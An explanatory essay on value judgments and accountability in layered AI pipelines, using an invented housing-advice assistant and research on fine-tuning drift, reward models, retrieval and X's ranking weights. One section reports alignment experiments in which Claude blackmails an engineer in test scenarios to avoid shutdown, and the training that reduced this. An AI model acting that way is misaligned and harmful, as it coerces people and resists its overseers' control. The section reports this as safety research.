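# Where value judgments sit in layered AI pipelines and who is accountable for them

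## What a layered AI pipeline is and what counts as a value judgment in it

An AI pipeline is the chain of parts that turns a user's request into an output or an action. One part is the trained model, which most people think of as "the AI". Others search for documents, rank them, block unwanted messages and add written instructions. A layer is a part that someone can change separately from the rest, and different organisations often supply different layers. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, trace this to a wider shift in how companies make software, with developers now assembling products from services that other firms run and still control. One of their examples is exam-monitoring software, sold to universities, that repackages Amazon's facial recognition.

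Every layer involves some choices that are purely technical and others that are value judgments, meaning choices between workable options that facts alone cannot settle because the answer depends on what or who one thinks matters. When a system harms someone, people want to know who made the choice behind the harm and who has to answer for it. Layering may make this harder to establish because no single organisation sees the whole system, but it may also help, because an investigator can inspect a separate part with a named supplier, and a customer can replace that part or set conditions for it in a contract.

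### One request through a housing-advice assistant

This example is invented, including the city's law. A city offers its residents an online assistant for housing questions. One company, the model provider, trains and serves the language model. A search company supplies the index of documents, and a safety company supplies a filter. Another firm, the integrator, assembles these layers into a product and writes the instructions. The city is the deployer, the organisation that uses the product on or for people.

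A tenant writes that her landlord wants her out by Friday because she owes two months' rent. She asks whether she can stay and keep him from getting in. She does not know that in her city a landlord needs a court order to remove a tenant.

Her message first goes to the safety company's classifier, a model that assigns text to categories such as allowed and blocked. The classifier scores it 0.4 for "help with an unlawful act" because the part about keeping the landlord out resembles messages about barricades and threats. The integrator has set the limit at 0.5, so the message goes through.

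The retriever then fetches documents for the model to read before it answers. Its embedder, a smaller model, turns the message into a list of numbers, and the retriever searches the index for passages whose numbers are close to the message's. It returns forty, including pages of the city's housing code, court forms, a tenants' union leaflet and a guide by a landlords' association. A ranker puts the forty in order, and the integrator's software keeps the top five, dropping the passage on court orders, which ranked sixth.

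The software then combines the system prompt, the five passages and the tenant's message into the text that the model will receive. A system prompt is a set of instructions that comes before the user's message and is usually hidden from the user. This one instructs the model to stay neutral between tenants and landlords, to avoid anything that reads like legal advice, and to suggest the city's free mediation service before mentioning the courts. Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, is the general technique of giving a language model retrieved documents before it answers.

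The model started as a base model, which has learned from large amounts of text but has not been trained as an assistant. Post-training then turned it into an assistant, using example answers and people's preferences between answers. This stage used a reward model, which scores answers as a stand-in for human preferences, and the people whose preferences it learned from liked calm, conciliatory replies. The post-trained model now drafts a friendly answer that advises the tenant to talk to her landlord and call the mediation service but doesn't mention court orders. The classifier checks the draft and finds nothing to block. The tenant reads the answer on the city's website, packs, and leaves on Friday.

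Each layer did roughly what its maker built it to do, and a woman gave up her home when nobody yet had the right to take it.

This kind of arrangement is ordinary. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes a customer-service chatbot for which one organisation supplies the model, another provides hosting, and a client's developer adds safety filters and specialist knowledge. Each party can generally see and control only what it manages. In the housing case, the search company has never read the system prompt, and the integrator does not know what sort of answer the model company's raters preferred. The number of layers also depends on who is looking. Neumann and Singh point out that an outside auditor sees a content-moderation service as a single component, while its own staff see a model, several filters and a queue of cases for review.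 For accountability, the useful level of detail is probably the one at which an identifiable party can change one part without changing the others, though some effects, including the tenant's answer, arise only from layers in combination.

### A test for value judgments

A choice counts as a value judgment if it meets three conditions:

1. Several options would work.
2. The options differ in who gains, or in what they treat as important.
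3. Data cannot choose between them without a premise about what matters.

The instruction to suggest mediation before the courts passes the test for a value judgment. The integrator could have told the model to begin with the tenant's rights, or to ask first whether a court had made an order, and any of these would give a usable product. Landlords tend to gain from mediation, and so does the city, whose courts are crowded. Tenants with a good defence gain from hearing about their rights at once. Even if the integrator counted settlements and lost homes under each version for a year, it would still have to decide how many quick settlements make up for one lost home.

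Now suppose the search company has to choose between two embedders that cost the same and run at the same speed. Housing lawyers have marked the right passage for a thousand past questions. Embedder A finds it 910 times and embedder B 840 times, and A does better in every language and for every type of household that the company checked. Under the test, this choice is not a value judgment, because nobody gains from B and the measurements are enough to decide. If A still did better overall but B did better on questions in Spanish, the choice would be a value judgment, because the company would have to decide whether a higher total outweighs worse answers for a smaller group.

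A sceptic could object that even the easy version assumes a value, that finding the right passage is good. Some philosophers go much further. Any method that learns from limited data has to add assumptions that the data do not supply. Johnson argued from this in 2024 that machine-learning algorithms are value-laden in their very operation, because scientific virtues such as simplicity cannot be separated from social and political values. One of Johnson's examples is a sleeping drug whose trials ignored differences between men's and women's metabolism. Treating the male body as the standard seemed simpler, and women took doses that were too high.

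Sterkenburg, in *Values in Machine Learning* (2025), finds some of these arguments too hasty. Designers often have reasons for a technique that concern only how well it will learn, and such reasons can justify choosing it. But Sterkenburg adds that applying these reasons in practice inevitably involves other kinds of judgment. The three-part test is a similar compromise. It assumes that people share the goal of getting the answer right, and is used to identify where their interests, or their ideas of what is important, differ.

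Sterkenburg also locates the values in engineers' choices, and borrows the philosopher Ward's distinction between the reasons that motivate a person and the reasons that would justify the act. A politician who owns a nursing-home company may vote for better care of the elderly to make money, while a real inequality justifies the vote. In software, a choice often has hardly any motive behind it, because somebody left a default setting in place. The setting still favours some people over others, and one can ask what justifies it.

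Technical vocabulary can make a value judgment hard to spot. *Valuation Pipelines in AI* (Mouser, 2025) examines how AI researchers turn fairness into a number. Each of several competing families of fairness metrics counts some things and leaves out others, so choosing a metric settles moral trade-offs in advance. Researchers mostly adopt whichever metric is popular. If the city orders an assistant that is "fair" to Spanish speakers, it might mean that they get answers as accurate as everyone else's, or that they keep their homes at the same rate as other tenants. A supplier that reports a single fairness score has chosen one of these meanings, perhaps without noticing.

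### How much evidence is enough

Value judgments also enter decisions that look purely factual. The main argument for this rests on inductive risk, the philosopher Carl Hempel's term for the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that scientists make value judgments when they accept or reject hypotheses. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. We require a high degree of confidence to accept that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison, but less for a batch of machine-stamped belt buckles, because a mistake about the drug would be morally worse.

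The classifier's limit of 0.5 is a decision of this kind. Suppose the score is a reliable probability *p* that a message really seeks help with an unlawful act. Let *B* be the harm of blocking an innocent message and *H* the harm of letting a guilty one through. Blocking then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *B*, and letting the message through has an expected cost of *p* × *H*, so blocking is better whenever

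*p* > *B* / (*B* + *H*).

If the two errors are equally bad, the limit is 0.5 and the tenant's message, at 0.4, gets through. Someone who thinks a missed threat is nine times as bad as a wrongly blocked question would set the limit at 0.1, and the tenant would get no answer, even though the evidence about her message is the same.

Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, showed that such decisions start long before anyone accepts a conclusion. The paper examined research on whether dioxins, a class of pollutants, cause cancer in rats. With a given experiment, a stricter standard of statistical significance means fewer false alarms but more missed effects. False alarms lead to needless regulation that costs industry money, while missed effects lead to weak regulation that harms public health. Only a better experiment reduces both errors, and a two-year study of 200 rats already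 cost roughly $3 million.

Describing the data raised the same difficulty. Pathologists examined the same set of rat-liver slides, from a study published in 1978, three times up to 1990, and the tumour counts differed each time. In the last round, seven experts could not agree and decided by majority vote. Calling every borderline slide harmless makes dioxin look safer than calling every one cancerous. Safety classifiers begin in much the same way. People label thousands of messages, some of them borderline, and those labels determine what a score of 0.4 will mean.

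The same problem arises when people interpret test results. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies the reasoning of Rudner and Douglas to a contest in predicting people's life outcomes, where low scores suggested that such outcomes are only weakly predictable. If that conclusion is mistaken, policy interventions will be less effective than they could have been. Wrongly concluding that outcomes are more predictable than they are would inflate hopes for algorithmic policy and misdirect public money. A city that declares its assistant good enough based on a test score runs the same kind of risk.

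Douglas sets limits on the argument. There is little point in weighing the consequences of an error when the chance of making it is negligible, and some errors, such as one about the coherence of atom beams, are unlikely to affect anyone outside the field. Values also never count as evidence, so wanting something to be true is still a bad reason to believe it.

The standard objection is that experts can leave the weighing to somebody else. Jeffrey (1956) argued in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses and let others decide, rather than accept or reject the hypotheses themselves. Suppose a test gives some probability that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. That probability might be high enough for a vet inoculating a pet monkey but too low for a doctor inoculating a child. Both can use the probability,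 but a single final verdict on the batch would serve one of them badly.

This is good engineering advice for the housing assistant. The safety company may also sell its classifier to the makers of a children's game, and no single limit would suit both customers, so it should supply the score and let each customer set the limit. Layering helps accountability here because it is clear who chose each limit.

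Rudner had anticipated the objection. He replied that reporting a probability of *p* means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is *p*, which again raises the question of how much evidence is enough. Jeffrey denied that scientists need to accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he counted this point among the most serious difficulties for his view and conceded that they might be fatal. Douglas has a reply that matters more for pipelines, which is that experts take risks at early stages that the final decision-makers never learn about. Suppose the safety company's labellers often disagreed about questions like the tenant's, and the company counted every split vote as "unlawful". The integrator can move the limit from 0.5 to 0.6, but it can't tell from the number 0.4 how the company counted split votes.

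Philosophers still disagree about how far this argument goes. Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* (2012) accepts critics' objections to Rudner's argument and rebuilds it for scientists who advise governments. Some defenders of value-free science recommend hedging, so that experts assert only what is practically certain. But a vaguer statement is safer from error partly because it gives less information to the person who must act, and *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values* (Hicks, Magnus and Wright, 2019) argues that enquiry involves trade-offs no formal method can resolve. Uygun Tunc and Tunc (2025) defend value-freedom as a long-run ideal that researchers pursue by controlling errors collectively. An integrator can assign accountability before this debate is settled. Jeffrey makes a strong case for leaving the limit to whoever knows the stakes, but the score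 still depends on earlier choices, so someone must be accountable for the labels as well as the limit.

### Accountability, cause, blame and liability

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a parliament, court, audit office, professional tribunal or even a journalist. The consequences can be as informal as bad publicity, but they must be possible.

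This excludes much of what people call accountability. If the integrator publishes its system prompt, that is transparency. A forum may need it, but it does not oblige anyone to justify anything. If the city consults tenants' groups before the launch, that is participation. The city's housing director is accountable in the full sense when the council summons them to explain why the assistant left out court orders. It is much less clear whether the model company is accountable to anybody, since its only tie to the city is through a contract with the integrator. Bovens was writing about European public bodies, but Cobbe and colleagues apply the same idea to software firms, such as a developer that must report to a regulator with the power to impose a penalty or require a design change. They also warn against treating accountability as a technical feature of a system. The housing assistant itself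 therefore cannot be accountable, though the organisations behind it can.

Being accountable for an outcome is also different from having caused it, being to blame for it or being legally liable for it. The cut-off after five passages was probably among the causes of the tenant's departure, because the sixth passage, which the model never received, covered court orders. The engineer who chose five to keep answers quick, and had no sign of trouble, deserves little blame for that. A manager who saw the same omission in testing and launched anyway deserves a lot. Liability depends on statutes, contracts and courts, and it need not follow blame. Bovens observes that courts can hold an organisation to account for a collective outcome without establishing which official did what. The city might therefore owe the tenant compensation even if nobody at city hall behaved badly, or the law might give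 her no claim against anyone. In either case, the council can demand an explanation, even before anyone has worked out the causes. When many people have contributed to an outcome, it is hard to hold any of them responsible, which scholars call the problem of many hands.

### The choice record

A forum can ask about a choice only if it knows someone made one. A choice record is a table with one row for each value judgment in the pipeline. Four rows for the housing assistant might look like this.

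| Choice | Rejected options | Who decided | Who can change it | Who can see it | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest mediation before the courts | Rights first; ask about a court order first | Integrator | Integrator, or the city through its contract | Integrator and city | Put 200 eviction questions to each version; lawyers count answers that omit court orders |
| Block messages that score above 0.5 | A limit of 0.1 or 0.8 | Integrator | Integrator | Integrator | Count both kinds of error in a labelled sample |
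| Count split votes among labellers as "unlawful" | Follow the majority; leave the message out | Safety company | Safety company | Safety company | Have tenants' lawyers relabel a sample, then compare |
| Reward conciliatory answers in post-training | Reward answers that state rights plainly | Model company | Model company | Model company | Ask the model the same questions without the system prompt |

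The column for rejected options follows Rudner's suggestion that objectivity lies partly in being precise about which value judgments people make in an inquiry and which they might have made instead. Without the alternatives, a limit of 0.5 looks like a property of the software. The record lists who made a choice separately from who can change it now, because they are often different parties. For example, an integrator may build on a setting that its supplier later locks. The visibility column shows which choices will be hard to ask about. The city can read the first row today, but it needs the safety company's cooperation even to learn that the third row exists.

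That dependence is the record's main weakness. Its compilers can list only the choices they recognise and can get information about, and a supplier may refuse to fill in its part. A row that describes a choice but doesn't name who made it is still of some use to the council, which then knows what to ask the integrator.

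## Finding the value judgments made in training

In the housing assistant's choice record, the row about rewarding conciliatory answers covers only one of the decisions the model company made in training. The others are hard to find from outside because the company made them before the integrator saw the model. A practical way to look for them is to go through the training steps in order and ask what alternatives would have worked at each one.

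The developer first trains a base model on text it has collected and filtered. Post-training then has two main stages. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate example answers, and preference training makes it more likely to give the kind of answer that wins comparisons with other answers.

### Which text goes in

A filter on training text scores pages much as the classifier scored the tenant's message, and the developer discards pages that score above some limit. Suppose the model company discards pages with a lot of swearing or with instructions for forcing locks. People who have just been locked out of their homes write angrily and ask how to get back in, so the filter would remove many of their posts but keep the guides that landlords' associations publish. This could happen without anyone at the company thinking about tenants. The limit still meets the test for a value judgment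 because a looser filter would also work, the two versions favour different people, and no measurement can settle how much swearing is worth accepting to keep those posts.

Filtering the training text can also make a model safer. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by O'Brien and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues in which filtering reduced the risk from deliberate attacks on the model. It also cites Maini and colleagues, who argue that without filtering, post-training has to make a model unlearn harmful patterns, which it does badly. The lasting effect of filtering is good for safety, but it suggests that an integrator who fine-tunes the model later may struggle to make up for a filter that removed too much.

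### Which answers the model imitates

Someone has to choose the example answers for supervised fine-tuning. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) studied what difference this choice makes. They trained four small base models from the Llama and Qwen families on two popular public datasets and saved copies of the models during training. One dataset, WildChat, contains real people's conversations with GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. The other, Alpaca, contains tens of thousands of instructions and answers that a language model wrote, starting from 175 human examples.

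Bhatia and colleagues asked each saved copy of the model 550 questions, five times each, with 50 questions on each of 11 topics such as immigration, abortion and the death penalty. Another model, GPT-4o, estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral, and the researchers averaged these probabilities by topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 92%. They measured a shift by subtracting the average probability of a stance at the start of a training stage from the average at the end. They call any such shift during training a "value drift", even if the developer wanted it. For deployed systems, the term is narrower and covers only changes nobody decided on in the values that outputs express.

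On immigration, fine-tuning the smallest Llama model on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, with nearly all of the rise in the first tenth of training. Fine-tuning the same model on Alpaca raised that probability by only 0.01, but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. The datasets lean the same way. Of the material related to the 11 topics, 72% is neutral in WildChat, while 67% is supportive in Alpaca. Developers use both datasets mainly to teach a model to follow instructions, so a team could easily choose between them on technical grounds without noticing that the choice also affects how the model talks about immigration.

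The label "neutral" covers both answers that avoid the subject and answers that set out both sides. When Bhatia and colleagues examined 500 neutral conversations from WildChat, 62% were refusals of some kind and 38% were balanced. A test that counts neutral answers would score both kinds the same, although a tenant facing eviction could use only the balanced account of her position.

### Whose preferences count, and how much

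Preference training needs pairs of answers with one marked as better. A person often makes that judgment, but Bhatia and colleagues note that developers also generate many of the popular datasets with language models and score the answers with an existing reward model. The preferences may then come from a model that another company trained for some other purpose.

Choosing how to combine the judge's scores is also a value judgment, even when the scores are weighted equally. UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, rates answers for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and how well they follow instructions, then averages the four ratings. Suppose one answer gets 1 for truthfulness and 5 for everything else, and another gets 4 throughout. Both average 4, so a helpful answer with a serious falsehood ties with a sound one. If the developer counted truthfulness twice, the sound answer would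 win by 4 to 3.4.

Bhatia and colleagues further trained their fine-tuned models on UltraFeedback and a second preference dataset, using three common methods. PPO trains the model against a reward model and penalises it for moving away from its starting point. DPO learns directly from pairs of better and worse answers, but still measures progress relative to the starting point. SimPO ignores the starting point and only requires the better answer to score higher than the worse one by a set margin. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that this stage causes "minimal to no value drift". The changes they report in the probability of a neutral answer after training on UltraFeedback fit that conclusion less well.

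| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | −0.05 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Immigration | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Climate change | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.24 |

Neutrality fell in all nine cases. With SimPO, support for action on climate change rose by 0.27, about 70% of the 0.38 shift that the paper treats as large. "Minimal" fairly describes the effect of PPO on abortion, but a developer who took it as a general rule might skip testing after this stage and miss a change that affects more than a quarter of the answers on a topic. The evidence does support the weaker claim that preference training on standard data usually moves a model's stances less than fine-tuning can.

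This is probably because the two answers in a standard pair differ mostly in length, tone and style, and seldom take different positions on anything important. To test this, Bhatia and colleagues had a model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one for a position and one against it, and marked the same side as the winner every time. DPO now raised support for immigration by 0.53, and when they reversed the marking, it raised opposition by 0.46. SimPO raised support by only 0.15, and PPO did not raise it. The choice of training method is therefore a value judgment when the paired answers differ in substance, even if engineers base it on stability and cost.

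PPO may be less steady than this result suggests. For models first trained on Alpaca, the paper lists PPO shifts of up to 0.54. But it gives identical figures for the Llama and Qwen models, so at least one set is probably a mistake.

### What the reward model inherits

Developers usually build a reward model by training an existing language model on preference pairs until it can score answers. Christian and colleagues investigated whether the original model's values affect those scores. They tested ten leading public reward models, six based on Meta's Llama and four on Google's Gemma, using 54 versions of a simple question. Half asked for the best thing, as in "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and half for the worst. The researchers then compared how highly each reward model ranked words from a dictionary that psychologists use to study values. Some of the words concern agency,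 or individual goals (freedom, success, ability), and others concern communion, or relationships (love, family, friendship).

The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher as answers to the positive questions than the Gemma-based models did, while the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for the negative questions. An earlier study by some of the same researchers examined two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. The Gemma version gave its highest scores to variations of "Love" and the Llama version to variations of "Freedom".

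That contrast overstates the difference. Among the ten highest-scoring words, the Gemma-based models averaged five about communion and none about agency. The Llama-based models averaged 3.67 about communion and 2.33 about agency, so they also favoured love and compassion, but less exclusively. Results for some other values are harder to interpret. Words about authority ranked higher in the Llama-based models both as the best thing and as the worst, which may just mean that those words score well in these models whatever the question.

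Public reward models differ in many ways besides their starting point, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own from a small Llama model and a small Gemma model, using identical preference data and training settings. The gap between the two was widest at the beginning, narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped shrinking. In further runs with between 13,000 and 106,000 preference pairs, more data helped, and it took roughly 100,000 pairs to mitigate the difference.

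Two other results suggest that 100,000 pairs may not always be enough to close the gap. When the researchers added a third model, Alibaba's Qwen, which leans towards communion even more than Gemma does, its gap with the others remained after the largest run. Another team's reward models, also based on Llama and Gemma, still showed a striking gap after more than 630,000 pairs. That team used a technique meant to preserve some of the original model's abilities, which may have preserved its leanings too.

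These runs alone do not locate the source in pretraining, because they began from versions of Llama and Gemma that Meta and Google had already post-trained. The evidence for pretraining is that the original base models show the same split in the probabilities they give to agency and communion words. Christian and colleagues tested mostly single words, and they tested reward models rather than finished assistants, so their results do not establish that an assistant trained with a Gemma-based reward model will send more tenants to mediation. They do show that a developer who picks a starting point for its reward model on performance alone may be unknowingly importing another company's values.

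### Why the base model's leanings survive

The mathematics of reward training gives a reason to expect this persistence. The developer wants answers with high rewards but does not want the model to change beyond recognition, so training maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The exact solution, which real training only approximates, is

P_tuned(*y* | *x*) = P_base(*y* | *x*) × exp(β × *r*(*x*, *y*)) / *Z*(*x*).

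Here *x* is the user's message and *y* a possible answer. P_base is the probability of that answer before this stage, *r* is its reward, and β sets how strongly the reward counts. *Z* rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Because P_base multiplies everything else, an answer that had zero probability before this stage still has zero afterwards, however high its reward.

Suppose the model has two possible answers to the tenant. Before reward training, it gives the conciliatory answer 80% of the time and the one that begins with her rights 20% of the time, odds of 4 to 1. If both earn the same reward, the odds stay the same. If the answer about rights earns one point more and β is 1, the odds fall to 4/*e*, or about 1.5 to 1, and the tenant still gets the conciliatory answer 60% of the time even though the reward model scores it lower. With β at 2, that share drops to 35%. Choosing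 β therefore means judging how far the raters' preferences should override what the model learned earlier.

The starting model in this formula has usually had supervised fine-tuning, so the leanings that survive include those Bhatia and colleagues traced to WildChat and Alpaca. The reward *r* can also inherit leanings. If the reward model was built from a language model that favours conciliation, it may understate how much the raters liked the answer about rights, and the one-point lead might shrink to half a point. The developer would then have to overcome the same leaning in both the starting model and the reward model.

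Anyone who asks a model company for its β also needs the formula, because the effect of β depends on where it appears. Christian and colleagues apply it to the reward, so a larger value moves the model further from where it started. Bhatia and colleagues, describing PPO, apply it to the penalty, which has the opposite effect.

### Training on the reasons

Example answers and preferences convey values indirectly, but a developer can also write down its intended values and train the model on that text. Anthropic's constitution, for example, describes how its Claude models should act and why. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested ways of using the constitution. Their test scenarios included one in which an AI could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down.

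They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations, which cut its misbehaviour rate only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%. A far smaller set of conversations in which Claude advises a user facing a dilemma worked just as well, although Claude itself faces no temptation in them. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

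Kutasov and colleagues suspect that Claude had been falling back on its pretraining text, which includes plenty of science fiction about AIs that behave badly. Misbehaviour was more common when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits that explanation. If they are right, some of the model's conduct came from novels that someone had included for different reasons. When the researchers used Anthropic's reward model to select training examples, the results were even worse than with the first set, probably because its scores for such situations were unreliable.

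Between pretraining and fine-tuning, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the models' intended behaviour. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on beforehand. Even an integrator who obtained all the example answers used in fine-tuning could therefore misjudge what the model had learned from them.

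It is also unclear how well such training carries over to new situations. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on scenarios close to the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Training on the advice conversations and the documents worked better, though the evidence comes from Anthropic's own models and a limited set of tests. Lindsey (2026) is less optimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published by the same company seven months later, writing that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A model that refuses to blackmail in a test may therefore still leave court orders out of its housing advice.

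### What an integrator can find out

The integrator of the housing assistant can learn a good deal about how a model behaves. Following Bhatia and colleagues, it can put the same eviction questions to several models a few times each and have housing lawyers classify the answers. It should leave out its system prompt at first, so that its instructions do not hide differences between the models. Where a company lets customers see the probabilities of individual words, the integrator can compare two models as Christian and colleagues compared Llama and Gemma.

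Finding out why a model behaves as it does is much harder. Bhatia and colleagues could trace a shift to WildChat because the dataset was public and they could train fresh copies of the same model on other data. An integrator that rents a finished model can't inspect its training data or train fresh copies for comparison. Unless the model company tells it, the integrator does not know which pages a filter removed, who rated the answers or how the company set β.

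The integrator is still accountable for its choice of model. The city's council cannot expect the integrator to justify a filter it has never seen, but can ask why the integrator chose this model over the alternatives and whether it compared them on questions like the tenant's. "The model came like that" is a weak excuse, because the model is a separate layer that the integrator could have replaced. The two rows below record one choice that the integrator can examine itself and one for which it depends on the model company.

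| Choice | Rejected options | Who decided | Who can change it | Who can see it | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build the assistant on this model | Two rival models of similar quality and price | Integrator | Integrator | Integrator and city | Put 200 eviction questions to all three models without a system prompt; lawyers count answers that state the tenant's rights |
| Fine-tune the model on example answers that avoid taking sides | Examples that state the law plainly | Model company | Model company | Model company, unless it publishes the data | The integrator can count evasive answers; only the model company can retrain a copy on other examples to see whether the evasion goes away |

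## Finding the value judgments in retrieval and ranking

Retrieval and ranking determine which passages reach the model. Even a model trained to state tenants' rights plainly may not mention court orders if it never receives the passage about them. An integrator that cannot retrain the model can usually rerun retrieval and ranking with different settings, which makes the value judgments in these steps easier to test.

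### From documents to passages

The search company first assembles a corpus, the collection of documents that the retriever can search. Suppose the landlords' association has published forty guides and the tenants' union one leaflet. Including everything available gives the landlords forty times as many chances to supply the answer, even though it sounds impartial. The retriever would also work with one document from each side, or with only official sources.

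The company then splits each document into passages, because a single list of numbers for a long page would blur its topics. One paragraph of the housing code might let a landlord end a tenancy after two months of unpaid rent, while the next allows only a court to order the tenant out. Short passages match questions more precisely, but they can separate a rule from the exception that protects the tenant. Longer passages keep the two together but give the model more text to process.

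Next, the embedder turns each passage into a list of numbers. Retrievers commonly compare these lists with the one for the tenant's message by cosine similarity:

cos(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (|*q*| × |*d*|).

Here *q* is the list for the question and *d* is the list for a passage. The top line multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds up the results, and the bottom line corrects for the size of the numbers. A score near 1 means a close match. Real lists contain hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. If the tenant's message has the list (3, 1), a passage about changing locks with the list (2, 1) scores 7/√50, or about 0.99, while a passage about court orders with the list (1, 3) scores 6/10, or 0.6.

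The tenant's message does not mention courts, so a passage full of phrases like "order for possession" scores low. A lawyer asking about the same eviction would use those phrases and find the passage. The search company could train the embedder on ordinary people's questions paired with the legal passages that answer them, or add legal terms to each question before searching. If it does neither, the retriever works best for people who already know some law.

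An embedder can also favour one group among equally correct answers. *Mitigating Bias in RAG* (Kim, Springer and colleagues, 2025) tested GTE-base, a small embedder, with questions such as who is famous for breaking athletic records, and checked whether the top document was about a man or a woman. On a scale from −1 (always men) to 1 (always women), GTE-base scored −0.25, a lean towards men. On political questions it scored −0.43, a lean towards liberal views. These scores also reflect the corpus, so an integrator that found a similar lean would have to swap either the embedder or the corpus to learn which supplier to question.

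Kim and colleagues used light extra training to produce versions of the embedder that leaned the other way, and these lost little accuracy on a general question-answering test. Accuracy scores alone would therefore not reveal the lean, and only testing the whole pipeline would show how much of it reaches the answer.

### What the cut-off hides

Finally, the software keeps only the *k* highest-ranked passages. Here *k* was five, so it dropped the sixth, which covered court orders. The tenant might see links to five sources, but she isn't told that there was a sixth. If the classifier had blocked her message, she would at least have known that something had gone wrong. Even a reviewer who checked every sentence of the answer against the five passages would find no mistake.

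Test results can hide the omission too. The search company's better embedder found the right passage for 910 of 1,000 questions, but that figure means little without the cut-off, the number of top results in which a passage counts as found. If the company used the first forty, an integrator that keeps only five still needs to know how often the right passage is among those five.

The integrator can look for such omissions by saving all forty passages and running the same questions with *k* set to five and then ten. If court orders appear only in the second set of answers, the cut-off probably excluded them from the first. Layering makes these omissions easier to find because the integrator can read the rejected passages, whereas nobody can list the facts that a model failed to recall from its training.

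Setting *k* to ten is not necessarily better, because more text makes answers slower and more expensive, and extra documents can affect how safely a model responds. The integrator could also keep *k* at five and reserve one place for the housing code. Choosing among these settings means weighing everyone's waiting time against omissions that harm a few people.

### Turning predictions into one score

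A ranker often starts with several predictions about each item and combines them into one score. It multiplies each predicted probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = *w*₁ × *p*₁ + *w*₂ × *p*₂ + …

Suppose a social media feed has room for one of two posts about renting. Post A is an angry complaint about landlords, and post B explains how to recover a deposit. The ranker predicts how likely the viewer is to click on each post, reply to it and call it useful in a survey.

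| Post | Click | Reply | Useful | Click + 5 × reply | Click + 5 × reply + 2 × useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.85 |

The first formula puts the complaint on top, and the second puts the advice on top. Both use the same predictions, so making those predictions more accurate would not settle which formula to use. Post B ranks first whenever the weight on "useful" is above 1.5, and leaving "useful" out of the formula gives it a weight of zero.

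A forum that wants to hold someone accountable for the result should ask who set the weights and on what grounds. If the company answers that weighting replies at 5 brings people back more often than weighting them at 2, the forum can ask why return visits are the goal.

### The weights that X publishes

In 2023 Twitter, now X, became the first major platform to publish its formula for combining predictions, as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan noted in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*. The formula's weights were not in the code, because the company changed them often and stored them separately. Later releases were mainly a demonstration version of the ranking model, according to Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026). X added the working weights on 13 August 2026.

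They have already changed. The December column below comes from *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, in which Mick, a user, describes the public code after reading it with Claude's help.

| Predicted action | August 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the post's link | 20 | 20 |
| Follow the author | 4 | 4 |
| Like | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Click on the post | 0.4 | 0.274 |
| Choose "not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 |
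| Report | −234 | −234 |

A reply had a weight of 5 in August, so on clicks and replies alone the angry post A would have scored 0.37 and post B 0.13. Antipov lists no weight for finding a post useful.

Each weight multiplies the probability that a particular viewer will do something, not the number of people who have done it. Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, misread the weights by describing a copied link as worth around 20 points, or 40 likes. On the same reasoning, people concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X added a note the day after the release explaining that a report is, on average, more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it needs a large weight to have any effect. On those figures, the average deduction for reports is less than 47% of the average gain from likes.

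Changes over time are just as easy to misread. Between August and December, X's penalty for "not interested" fell from the equivalent of 86 likes to 79. X increased the penalty itself by 29%, which on its own looks like a tougher line on unwanted posts, but it increased the weight on likes by 42%.

X then adjusts the weighted sum. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, which walks through the August code, X multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the viewer does not follow by 0.75. It progressively reduces the scores of repeated posts by one author, down to a quarter of the original. It can move one little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers up to about fifteenth place. If two people follow each other, the reply weight for their original posts rises from 5 to 20. Someone who looked only at the main weights would miss these choices about whose posts deserve attention.

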